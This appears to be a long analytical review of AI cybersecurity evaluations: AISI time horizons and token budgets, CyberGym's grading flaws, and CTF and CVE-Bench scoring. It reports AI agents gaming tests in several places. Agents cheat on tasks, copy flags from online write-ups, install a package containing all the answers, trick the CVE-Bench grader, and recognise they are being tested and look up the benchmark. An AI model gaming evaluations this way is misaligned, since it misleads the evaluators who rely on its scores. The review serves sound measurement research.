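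Suppose a model attempts a long task five times. It succeeds twice without cheating, succeeds twice by cheating and fails once. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 67% if the testers drop the cheating runs. The longest tasks largely determine where a strong model's curve falls, so a few such decisions could change its time horizon substantially.

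### Resampling tasks and runs

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so its uncertainty has no simple formula like the one for 3 successes in 10 runs. AISI estimates the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap treats the data as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them to see how much the result changes. A hierarchical bootstrap draws samples at two levels.

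For a suite of 70 tasks with five runs each, AISI first draws 70 tasks at random with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. For each task drawn, it then draws five times from that task's five runs, again with replacement. It fits the curve to the resampled data and records the 80% time horizon. AISI repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

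The two levels correspond to the two parts of Miller's formula, variation from the choice of tasks and random variation between runs of the same task. A bootstrap that resampled only the runs would ignore the uncertainty from the choice of the 70 tasks, so its interval would usually be too narrow.

The method works poorly when a model succeeds at nearly every task. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of these six in every run. In a simple bootstrap, any given task is missing from about 37% of the samples. When the sixth task is missing, the sample contains no failures on long tasks and little evidence of where the curve starts to fall, so the estimated time horizon can be enormous.

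Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. This is why AISI's error bars for these two models extend so far upward, and AISI accepts that both models are at the limit of what the suite can measure.

The bootstrap can also make a result look too certain. If a model succeeds in five of five runs, every resample of those runs also contains five successes, yet the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. Resampling the tasks as well restores some of the missing uncertainty, but it can't restore much with only six long tasks.

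The error bars also don't cover mistakes in the expert times. AISI timed only a few people on the six longest tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower. If a task that AISI lists at ten hours really takes six, it has the same wrong time in all 1,000 samples.

### How fast the time horizon doubles

To measure the pace of progress, AISI takes the best models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon at the 80% rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer.

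Doubling every 8 months means growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growth by a factor of 5.9.

The trend is based on so few models that one unusual result could determine it. To check this, AISI left out each model in turn and fitted the curve again. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months in these fits, all of which excluded Mythos Preview. This suggests that no single model determines the trend, but the range isn't a confidence interval for the doubling time. AISI used the same test for all the models, so an error in the test would affect every fit.

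If every expert time were too long by the same factor, all the time horizons would be too long as well, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would change the doubling time. For example, if the measured time horizon rose from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 23.5 months, it doubled five times, or once every 4.7 months. If the 8-hour tasks really take experts 4 hours, it doubled only four times, or once every 5.9 months.

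Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI thought it unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were poorly suited to answering this, because when a model solves every long task, evaluators can tell that its time horizon is long, but not whether it is 15 hours or 50.

Estimates from other tests are similar to AISI's February figure. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The independent cyber study found a doubling time of about 5 months. It combined five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take a person less than a minute to capture-the-flag puzzles that take hours.

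The independent study used the 50% success rate and AISI's February estimate used 80%, but the trends may still be comparable. If the curve has the same steepness for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both success rates, which is consistent with this.

A mistake in AISI's expert times can't explain why the three estimates agree, because they use different tasks. All three still measure difficulty in human hours, which AISI calls inexact because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. The agreement is good evidence that progress on such tests has been fast, but weaker evidence about how soon a model could break into a particular kind of defended network.

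### Two token budgets for two questions

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons but up to 100 million for a run on The Last Ones. The smaller budget shows how much more each new model can do with the same resources, while the larger one comes closer to showing what a determined attacker could achieve.

AISI acknowledges that the small budget understates what models can do. It keeps the cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5, for instance, solves the sixth long task in every run without the cap.

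The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer, and that the relationship is fairly regular across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. A fixed token cap therefore lowers success rates mainly on long tasks, which have the most influence on a strong model's time horizon.

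The token cap makes the doubling time harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models need fewer tokens for the capture-the-flag tasks they can solve. A new model could get a longer time horizon under the cap by using fewer tokens, even if it couldn't solve any new tasks with an unlimited budget. But they also found that newer models solve harder tasks when they have more tokens, and the cap hides this progress. The doubling time at 100 million tokens might be shorter or longer than 4.7 months, and the current suite is too easy to show which.

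AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1.25 million to 2.5 million, but takes 40 times as many extra tokens.

A token cap can greatly change a result. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, at most six of those runs could have succeeded.

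Testers don't have to choose one budget in advance. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, then plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each point. Suppose five runs each have a cap of 100 million tokens. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 20 and 70 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The success rate is 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million, 60% at 50 million and 80% at 100 million. The same runs give all four figures, provided the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap. The fuzzing audit likewise advises plotting results over time.

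Such a curve also helps show whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Improvement is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. All ten models examined on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint had plateaued. AISI had found that the first Mythos checkpoint kept improving up to the token limit.

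The threshold is very strict for a single range. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run raises the average score by 1/160, or about 0.6 percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives 2.1, well above the threshold. A plateau on The Last Ones therefore means that the runs made no net gain in steps while using the second 50 million tokens. This is fairly good evidence that the unfinished Mythos runs were stuck, though a different scaffold might have let them make further progress.

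Newer models also became more reliable on the capture-the-flag tasks. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as "unlocked" when at least two of a model's five runs succeed, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. It does this well, since a task with a true success rate of 10% would pass only about 8% of the time. But a task with a true rate of 30% would pass less than half the time, so some newly unlocked tasks may be ones that earlier models could already solve occasionally.

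A token budget can distort comparisons just as a fuzzing timeout can. AFLFast looked better than AFL after six hours but worse after 24. A larger budget doesn't always change the ranking, though. AISI first compared open models with older closed ones on 70 tasks, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5. These pairings stayed the same with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. Changing the kind of test made more difference. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5.

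Runs with equal token budgets can also differ greatly in cost. A 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. The extra runs would help a lot if DeepSeek V4-Pro failed by chance, but very little if it got stuck at the same step every time.

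## CyberGym: did the crash come from the intended bug?

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so it avoids most of the sampling error that AISI has with ten runs on one network. At a score around 85%, the 95% margin of error is a little under ±2 percentage points, even with one trial per task, if the tasks are independent. But CyberGym's grader doesn't check which bug caused a crash, so the score may include crashes that didn't come from the intended bug.

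### From a fuzzer's crash to a task

Every task starts with an input that OSS-Fuzz found to crash a real program. OSS-Fuzz keeps rerunning that input on new versions until the crash stops. Wang and colleagues then search the last day's changes for the one that stopped the crash and treat it as the patch. They also have GPT-4.1 rewrite the developers' note on the patch as a description of the bug. The median description has 24 words, while the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code.

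In the standard setting, Level 1, the agent gets the description and the old code. It can run inputs on the old program without limit, but it doesn't see the fixed version or the original crash report. Level 0 omits the description, Level 2 adds the crash report, and Level 3 adds both the crash report and the patch.

The tasks looked very hard in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full set without extended reasoning, 17.9%. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. By August 2026, the model card *GLM-5.3* listed 84.5% for that model, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Three rivals were within 1.2 points of it. Anthropic left CyberGym out of its report on Claude Mythos 5.1 because the benchmark was saturated, meaning that leading models score too near the maximum for it to separate them.

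### How the two-version check works and fails

CyberGym uses differential testing, which means running the same input on two versions of a program and comparing the results. An input passes if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. If the patch is the only difference between the versions, such an input must have triggered the bug that the patch removed. Wang and colleagues therefore write that a pass "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses".

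Testing the patched version as well as the vulnerable one is worthwhile. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 cases in which scripts from AI-driven vulnerability research were meant to demonstrate a known bug. Seventeen of the scripts reported triggering the bug, but 11 of those produced the same signal on the patched software. Some forced a crash to simulate the vulnerability. A grader that ran only the vulnerable version would have accepted them.

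However, the reasoning also requires that the two versions differ in nothing else that matters and that the patch removes the bug completely. Suppose the old program contains the intended bug, A, and an unrelated bug, B:

| Changes in the fixed version | Bug the input triggers | Old version | Fixed version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A fixed | A | Crash | No crash | Correct pass |
| Only A fixed | B | Crash | Crash | Correct fail |
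| A and B both fixed | B | Crash | No crash | Wrong pass |
| A only partly fixed | A, by a route still open | Crash | Crash | Wrong fail |

An input can also be wrongly marked as a fail when the patch works perfectly. It may trigger bug A in the old version but, in the fixed version, run past that point and trigger bug B.

The grader can't distinguish these cases because it checks only each program's exit code. *CyberBinGym* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own two-version test. *CyberFactory* (2026), by contrast, defines a crash on CyberGym as the "target sanitizer failure", which assumes that the intended bug caused the crash, although an exit code can't show this.

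Wang and colleagues noticed part of the problem. Their agents produced 759 crashes on fixed versions, and some of these crashes exposed 18 incomplete patches. For those tasks, they replaced the fixed version with the first version that fully fixed the bug. This prevents wrong fails but could allow more wrong passes, because a later version usually contains more unrelated fixes.

Feedback from the fixed version would make wrong passes even easier, because an agent could try one crash after another until one happened to pass. Tencent (2026) first reported 85.1% for its Xuanwu Atuin AI system, then learned from the CyberGym team that part of the run had used such feedback. Tencent replaced the feedback with an internal reviewer that checks whether a crash fits the description, and the system scored 84.0%. The small drop doesn't measure how much the feedback helped, since each figure comes from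 a single run.

### An audit of all 1,507 tasks

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked every task for such problems. They define the intended bug as the one behind the original crash report. A language model, deepseek-flash, compared the description, the patch and the two versions with that report, in two separate rounds per task. The two rounds gave the same result for 1,400 tasks, and human experts decided the other 107.

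Ding and Wu labelled 338 tasks, or 22.4%, as inconsistent:

| Category | Tasks | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage inconsistency | 205 | The fixed version still contains a bug that fits the description |
| Joint mismatch | 110 | The description and the patch both concern a different bug |
| Misleading description | 14 | Only the description is wrong |
| Patch mismatch | 9 | Only the patch is wrong |

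In 178 of the 205 coverage cases, the patch had only partly fixed the intended bug. In the other 27, the description was broad enough to also match a separate bug.

The task for rawspeed, a library that decodes raw photographs, shows how a partial fix can make the grader wrongly fail an input. The old code could calculate a pixel position beyond the end of a row in two places, one for red and blue pixels and one for green, and the patch corrected only the first. An input from GLM-5.3 crashed the old version at exactly the location in the crash report. It also crashed the patched version, apparently in the green code, so the grader rejected it.

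In CyberGym's task for perfetto, a performance-tracing tool, the description concerns how one function handles return values, but the real crash occurred in an unrelated part of the program. An agent at Level 1 can't notice the mismatch because it never sees the crash report.

The figure of 338 is not a count of wrongly graded attempts. The nine patch mismatches don't affect Level 1, because neither the agent nor the grader uses the patch file. In the run that Ding and Wu studied, 147 of the 205 tasks with coverage problems still ended in a pass, since many inputs reach the part of the bug that the patch did fix.

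Ding and Wu judged that in 217 tasks the fixed version still had at least part of the intended bug, while Wang and colleagues had found only 18 incomplete patches. Wang and colleagues found fewer partly because they looked only at crashes their agents happened to produce. But Ding and Wu mostly read the code without running it, so some of the bugs they listed may be impossible to trigger.

Faulty tasks may also help explain why the leading scores have stalled near 84%. GLM-5.3 passed 90.0% of the tasks with no detected inconsistency and only 69.2% of the others. But the two groups may differ in difficulty for other reasons, and Ding and Wu did not repair any tasks to see whether the scores would rise.

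### Tracing each crash to its bug

Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3 once on every task to see which bugs an agent triggered, since an audit of the tasks can't show this. They used Claude Code as the scaffold, with a four-hour limit and no web tools. The agent had to name one final input per task, as CyberGym's leaderboard now requires, and only that input counted.

Of the 1,507 final inputs, 1,286 (85.3%) passed and 149 crashed both versions. In the remaining 72 tasks, the agent produced no crash or no final input. Ding and Wu then put the 1,435 crashing inputs through three steps:

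1. **Is there a usable crash report?** Some programs stopped without a valid sanitizer report, for example because they ran out of memory. Ding and Wu recorded these 15 inputs as "insufficient evidence".
2. **Does the crash signature match?** A signature here consists of the type of error and the last three functions of the program's own code on the call stack. If an input had passed and its signature matched the original crash's, Ding and Wu counted it as the intended bug. This settled 782 inputs.
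3. **Do the crashes have the same root cause?** For nearly all of the other 638, deepseek-flash read the crash reports and the code, traced each error back to its source and decided whether the two crashes came from the same mistake. It didn't see the description, the patch or the audit's label for the task.

The signature in the second step is a form of stack hashing, which can split one bug into several or merge several into one. Ding and Wu avoid the splitting problem by sending mismatches to the third step instead of rejecting them.

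One case shows how crashes caused by the same bug can look unrelated. A program read a length from a file and failed to reject negative values. In the original crash, the length was −2³¹. The program treated it as an unsigned 32-bit number, 2³¹, and the crash report recorded a failure to allocate that many bytes (2 GiB). GLM-5.3's input had a different negative length, and the sanitizer reported a negative size instead.

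The verdicts were as follows:

| Result on CyberGym | Intended bug | Another bug | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (1,286) | 1,187 | 89 | 10 |
| Crashed both versions (149) | 20 | 124 | 5 |

If a pass also has to involve the intended bug, GLM-5.3's score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%.

### A font file without the faulty table

One example of a wrong pass involves HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on the screen. Some fonts contain a table of rules for replacing one character shape with another. The intended bug was that HarfBuzz read this table without checking it properly, so a malformed table could make the program read memory it shouldn't.

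GLM-5.3's input was a font with no such table, so it couldn't have triggered that bug. It crashed a different part of HarfBuzz, which used a number from the font file to look up an entry in a list without checking that the list was long enough.

HarfBuzz's developers had also corrected this second mistake, in a separate change between the old version and the fixed one. The font therefore crashed only the old version, and CyberGym recorded a pass. The audit had found nothing wrong with this task. Of the 89 wrong-bug passes, 39 came from tasks with no detected inconsistency, so repairing the faulty tasks would not prevent all of them.

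### What the fall of 6.6 points contains

The difference between 85.3% and 78.8% is 99 tasks, and they do not all deserve the same interpretation.

In ten of these 99 attempts, nobody knows which bug the input triggered. If all ten triggered the intended bug, the score would rise from 78.8% to 79.4%. In the other 89, the reviewer decided that the input had triggered a different bug. But 28 of these were joint mismatches, where the description concerned the wrong bug, so the agent may have done what it was told. Ding and Wu would have to read the records of those 28 attempts to find out. Counting them all as passes would raise the score from 78.8% to 80.6%.

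The stricter score also leaves out 20 inputs that apparently triggered the intended bug but failed because they crashed the fixed version too. Counting them, GLM-5.3 triggered the intended bug in 1,187 + 20 = 1,207 tasks, or 80.1%.

All of these figures are below 85.3%, so the original score probably overstates how often the model reproduced the intended bug. The size of the overstatement depends on the definition and on whether the verdicts are right.

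### How reliable are the verdicts?

Ding and Wu ran a blind review of the audit's task labels, but not of the verdicts on GLM-5.3's crashes. Two reviewers independently examined each of 90 tasks, drawn from the 1,400 that the language model had labeled consistently. They changed two labels, both of which had wrongly reported a coverage problem. In one case, the fixed version contained a later repair that the audit had overlooked.

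Both errors were among the 25 coverage labels in the sample, an error rate of 8% with an exact 95% interval of 1% to 26%. The reviewers found no mistakes among 40 tasks the audit had cleared, which is compatible with overlooked problems in up to about 7.5% of such tasks, or 85 of the 1,134 in that group. The figure of 338 could therefore be somewhat too high or too low, but the review gives little reason to think it is badly wrong.

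The verdicts on crashes have no such check. Ding and Wu acknowledge this and give no error rate for the verdicts. Of the 1,286 passes, 494 reached the root-cause review, which attributed 89 of them to another bug. If the reviewer misattributed one in ten of the inputs that did trigger the intended bug, about 45 of the 89 would be errors, and the score would be about 81.8% instead of 78.8%.

Errors in the signature step would have the opposite effect. Two bugs can crash in the same three functions with the same type of error, and the procedure would count both as the intended one. If this happened in 5% of the 782 matches, another 39 passes would be wrong and the score would fall to about 76.2%. Human reviewers could narrow this range considerably by checking a random sample of about 100 verdicts from each step.

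Chance error matters less here. Even if we treat the 1,286 passes as a random sample, the 95% interval for the share judged to have triggered the wrong bug is about 5.7% to 8.4%. But these passes come from one model in one run, and another model could have a quite different rate.

A newer benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), includes a check of this kind in the score. The agent must exploit a given bug to read a secret flag. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first used that bug or got the flag another way. When Anthropic tested its models on ExploitGym, each model judged its own attempts. Experts had checked the judging procedure against attempts they had audited themselves, whereas Ding and Wu's reviewer has not had such a check. A model may still overlook its own mistakes, so using the same judge for every model would make the comparison fairer.

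### Could the wrong-bug passes change the ranking?

The top four scores in Z.ai's table are 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for an Anthropic model, 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.3% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. (The table attributes the 83.8% to Claude Fable 5. It matches the score that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, the same model without its cyber safeguards. Fable 5 normally hands such tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, which scored 78.1%.)

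A gap of 1.2 points is about 18 tasks, but the stricter rule cut GLM-5.3's total by 99. The order wouldn't change if every model lost the same number of tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by 78.6% to 77.9% if it lost only 5 points while GLM-5.3 lost 6.6.

The losses may differ between agents, because one may stop at the first crash while another checks that the crash fits the description. Tencent built its internal reviewer to do this. But nobody has published a check of the same kind for a second model, so it is unknown whether the ranking would change.

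The ranking of the top four is already weak for other reasons. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 comes from a single run, and Ding and Wu got a score 0.8 points higher for the same model under slightly different settings. The scaffold can make a much larger difference. GLM-5.1, an older model, scored 84.0% in Tencent's system, while Z.ai had reported 68.7% for it with Claude Code.

Testers could find out whether the ranking holds by saving every model's final inputs, running the same identity check on all of them, and comparing the models task by task. Even if that check identified every bug correctly, a lead of 14 tasks, about the current gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could easily be luck. For example, both models might trigger the intended bug in most tasks, with only the first doing so in 82 and only the second in 68. If the models were equally good, each of those 150 tasks would be equally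 likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

Checking whether a crash came from the intended bug wouldn't always require a language model. CyberGym's maintainers could run each input on the versions between the old one and the fixed one, as the fuzzing auditors did for cxxfilt, to find where the crash stops. In the HarfBuzz case, it should have stopped at the separate correction rather than at the patch for the table. A reviewer would still have to judge some cases, but far fewer.

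### Does any real bug count?

Whether the crash came from the intended bug may not matter to someone worried about AI hacking. The flaw in HarfBuzz was real, HarfBuzz's developers thought it worth fixing, and GLM-5.3 found a way to trigger it in a large program. An attacker can use whichever bug works. The agent at Level 1 also isn't given the crash report, so an input that fits the description is a reasonable answer even if it triggers a different bug from the intended one.

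This argument does support the claim that a model can find and trigger memory errors in unfamiliar code. The unintended crashes can even be valuable. Of the 759 crashes that Wang and colleagues collected on fixed versions, 35 also occurred in the latest versions of the programs, and these led to the discovery of nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

But if any real bug counts, CyberGym's scoring makes little sense. The grader rejected 124 of GLM-5.3's inputs that apparently triggered another bug, and these may show as much skill as the 89 it accepted. The only difference is whether the developers happened to fix the other bug before the second version. A consistent rule would count every crash of the old version, which would give GLM-5.3 a score of 95.2%.

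Anthropic's figures show that such a test would be even more saturated than CyberGym is now, with many models near 100%. Mythos 5 reproduced the target bug in 83.8% of tasks by CyberGym's usual rule but produced at least one crash in 99.4%. Opus 4.8's figures were 78.1% and 95.7%. The test would also be rather easy, because the agent would be searching old versions of programs that may contain several bugs. Anthropic's own test on fully patched programs is better evidence for the broader claim. In that test, Mythos 5 got no description of any bug and still caused a memory error in 80.0% of about 830 targets.

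An adaptation of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues in Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of AI tests, reports inputs that also crash the fixed version under a separate heading, "New Vuln". Separating the two outcomes is sensible, but the name is too optimistic, because an input can crash the fixed version through the intended bug if the patch was incomplete. (The adaptation's statistics need care too. Its preliminary table gives a standard error of 0.483 for seven successes in ten tasks, which is actually the standard deviation. The standard error is about 0.15.)

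The argument doesn't justify the claim that a model reproduces a particular vulnerability 85% of the time. A crash from a different bug is the wrong result for a defender who needs to know whether a reported bug affects the version they use, or for an attacker who wants to exploit a newly published bug before everyone has installed the patch.

A crash also doesn't show that an attacker could take control of the program. *CyberBinGym* notes that passing a two-version test can encourage an agent to keep working on a bug that will never give it the control it needs. Z.ai's table suggests that a model's skill at causing crashes can differ widely from its skill at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 had the highest CyberGym score, but on ExploitGym's 869 tasks it produced 105 successful exploits within two hours, while the best model produced 216.

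## Capture-the-flag benchmarks: solved, remembered or looked up

A CTF flag looks like better evidence than a crash. Many different bugs can crash a program, but only one string is the flag. The grader, however, checks only the string and not where the agent got it. An agent can obtain a correct flag in at least five ways:

- It exploits a weakness in the target.
- It reads a flag that the target shows to anyone who looks.
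- It remembers a solution from its training data.
- It finds a solution online during the test.
- It attacks the grader or the files around it.

Breaking into a grader is an awkward case because it is also hacking. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this problem is built into security tests, since an agent that is good at finding weaknesses will also be good at finding them in the test. They cite BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. After about 30 million tokens, some agents began to recognize that they were taking a test and searched for the benchmark itself. AISI's larger token budgets are well above 30 million.

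### How CTF-ABACUS classifies a run

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often agents solve a task, remember the answer or look it up. Their system, CTF-ABACUS, uses the trace, the full record of an agent's commands, their outputs and the model's reasoning. They collected 1,435 runs, each limited to a cost of $3, in which six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted 240 tasks from four benchmarks, almost always once per model. The researchers excluded 47 runs that they couldn't evaluate. In the remaining runs, the agents recovered 1,056 flags.

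CTF-ABACUS processes each trace as follows:

1. Put the commands and outputs in order, and label each step with a stage of the attack (such as gathering information or exploitation) and a technique.
2. Find where the flag first appears. It may come from the target, from an outside source or only from the model's reasoning.
3. Find the first step, if any, that actually exploits the target.
4. Compare the two. If the exploit came first, the run is a "genuine solve". If the target revealed the flag with no exploit before it, the run is an "undemonstrated exploit".

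The third step requires judgment. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did it separately, and the main results use Claude's verdicts. Humans decided all 127 cases in which the flag appeared only in the tested model's reasoning.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After an observed exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read from the target, with no exploit observed | 151 | 14.3% |
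| Remembered | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags backed by an observed exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four benchmarks. Cybench had the lowest share, though the agents recovered only about 85 flags there.

Security researchers also judged 92 runs again without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of its "undemonstrated exploit" labels, which works out to 72 of 77 and 13 of 15. The second figure is imprecise because it rests on so few runs (the exact 95% interval is 60% to 98%). If the same error rates held for all the flags, about 50 genuine solves would lose that label and about 20 other runs would gain it, so the share backed by an exploit would fall only from 73% to 70%.

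### "Not demonstrated" does not mean "cheated"

In 115 cases, the model worked out the answer by reasoning, and a human confirmed it. All six models solved a task called rev-76 this way. This is a valid way to solve a puzzle even though no attack took place, so the table doesn't show that the agents cheated for 27% of their flags.

The 151 flags that agents read from the target are harder to interpret. In a task called robust_cbc, the flag was exposed and all six models read it. An agent told to find a flag follows its instructions by reading an exposed one, so the flaw is in the task.

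In other cases, reading the flag may have been the intended solution. CTF-ABACUS has no official solutions for comparison, so it must infer whether a step counts as an exploit. An agent that lists the readable text inside a program might be doing the analysis the task calls for, or might have stumbled on a flag the designers forgot to hide. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy tasks even a human reviewer can't always tell which.

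Only 17 flags, or 1.6%, were remembered or looked up, and some of these came from broken tests. The paper describes two such runs in detail, and in both the agent couldn't reach what it needed over the network. DeepSeek V4 Pro called its task "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 took the flag for a Cybench task from the competition organizers' write-up on GitHub. Neither run shows whether the model could have carried out the attack. The fairest treatment would be to repair the task and repeat the run, as with the server outages in Erdem's experiment.

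CTF-ABACUS can also make the opposite error and record a genuine solve when a model remembers a published solution and carries out its steps on the target. The trace in such a case still shows an exploit followed by a flag. The 1.6% is therefore a minimum for how often published solutions helped.

A simple filter can't replace this kind of review. Milner and colleagues tried to spot unsupported flags by searching for keywords in the command that first produced each flag. The filter matched 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries and 28.2% of those backed by an exploit, so it was almost useless for telling them apart.

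### Does verification change the ranking?

When only flags backed by an observed exploit count, each model's score falls by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (The paper reports these drops as percentages, but only points fit its totals, since the overall success rate falls from about 76% to 55%, which is 21 points or 27% in relative terms.) This rule also removes credit for the 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning. If those flags counted, the average drop would be about 12 points.

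The rank correlation between the raw and verified scores was 0.60. By the formula given earlier for fuzzer rankings, six models would have this correlation if, for example, the top model fell to fourth place, the next three each moved up one, and the last two swapped. A change of this size seems like a serious problem for anyone who chooses a model by its flag count.

But there is little sign that flag counts favor particular models. All six lost similar amounts, and differences between models explained less of the variation in these losses than one would expect by chance. The ranking probably changed because the models' scores were close to begin with. Each model made only one pass through the tasks, so its raw score has a margin of error of about ±5.5 points. A second pass with the ordinary grader might have changed the ranking too, but Milner and colleagues didn't run one.

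The results for individual benchmarks fit this explanation. On tasks from Hack The Box, a security training site, the models typically recovered 87% of the flags, which left little room for their scores to differ. The correlation there was −0.06. On Cybench it was 0.88, even though Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, so a large correction to the scores doesn't necessarily change the models' order.

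The benchmark matters more than the model here, but repairing a few bad tasks wouldn't be enough. Agents recovered at least one flag on 196 tasks. Even if worked-out answers count as supported, a third of these tasks had both supported and unsupported flags, and only five exposed their flag to all six models.

### Reused tasks against live competitions

Traces can't reveal everything a model remembers, so another approach uses tasks whose solutions nobody has published yet. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025. Its software made all the agents look like one team to the organizers and passed on only the first correct flag for each task, while each agent saw only its own progress. This kept the agents independent without filling the scoreboard with fake teams.

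The researchers tested three older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each with two scaffolds. For comparison, they ran the same six combinations on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Each agent had up to three tries per task.

The agents solved 14.4% of the reused tasks on average, but only 6.3% of the 176 live ones. All six combinations did better on the reused tasks. The best combination solved 35 of 180 reused tasks and 17 of 176 live ones, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01. All six attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't independent, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

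One explanation is contamination, since the reused tasks have public write-ups and the models' training data runs into 2024 or 2025. The other is that the live tasks were harder. Lee and colleagues tried to check this using event weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions and bases the weights on participation, results and community votes. The live competitions averaged 39.6 and the older ones 31.6, so by this measure the live ones were somewhat harder.

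The live competitions varied widely in weight, however. Three of the five had weights of about 25, below the average for the older ones, while UIUCTF and SekaiCTF had weights of 69 and 55. Only one of the six combinations earned a rank at SekaiCTF, so the others presumably solved nothing there. Leaving out SekaiCTF's 37 tasks would raise the live average to at most 7.8%, still far below 14.4%, so one very hard competition doesn't explain the gap. But a weight describes a whole event, not its individual tasks, and Zhang and colleagues, who built Cybench, describe the NYU tasks as university-level.

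Lee and colleagues also told agents to use no "pre-trained knowledge" about the task and to rely on their own reasoning. For two models, the number of reused tasks solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute much of this fall to contamination. That is possible, but a model can't simply switch off its memory on request, and the instruction might also discourage it from using ordinary security knowledge. The fall could also be due to chance (p is about 0.1 if the results are independent). The researchers didn't try the same instruction on live tasks, where an equal fall would have ruled out contamination as the reason.

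Contamination and difficulty probably both contribute to the gap, but the experiment can't separate their effects, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A better comparison would use tasks from the same annual competition, from before and after a model's training cutoff. A sudden drop in the model's performance at the cutoff, without a similar drop for human teams, would be much stronger evidence of contamination.

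The evidence of cheating during the test is more direct. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of the scaffolds, its success rate on the reused tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied the flag from a public source in 63 cases and followed a write-up in eight. One agent installed a software package for using the benchmark, and the package contained every flag.

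The higher success rate amounts to 62 additional solves across the three models. The 71 cases aren't directly comparable with that figure, because agents had several tries at each task, but they are enough to account for the whole improvement. The prompt also required agents to start with a web search and suggested looking for "techniques and solutions", so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would cheat without encouragement. The results show that a benchmark with public answers can't measure the benefit of web search, which human players routinely and legitimately use.

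The three models ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks. This is weak evidence that contamination doesn't change rankings, because two random orderings of three models match one time in six. The live results were also very close, with GPT-4.1 solving 26 tasks across its two scaffolds, Gemini 22 and Claude 18.

### The CVE-Bench repairs

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 severe, publicly known weaknesses in web applications. Its grader looks for signs that an attack has worked, and agents could produce two of these signs without a real attack.

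In some CVE-Bench tasks, the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang (*CVE-Bench v2.0*) became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a difficult task. They changed the server to accept requests only from the web application.

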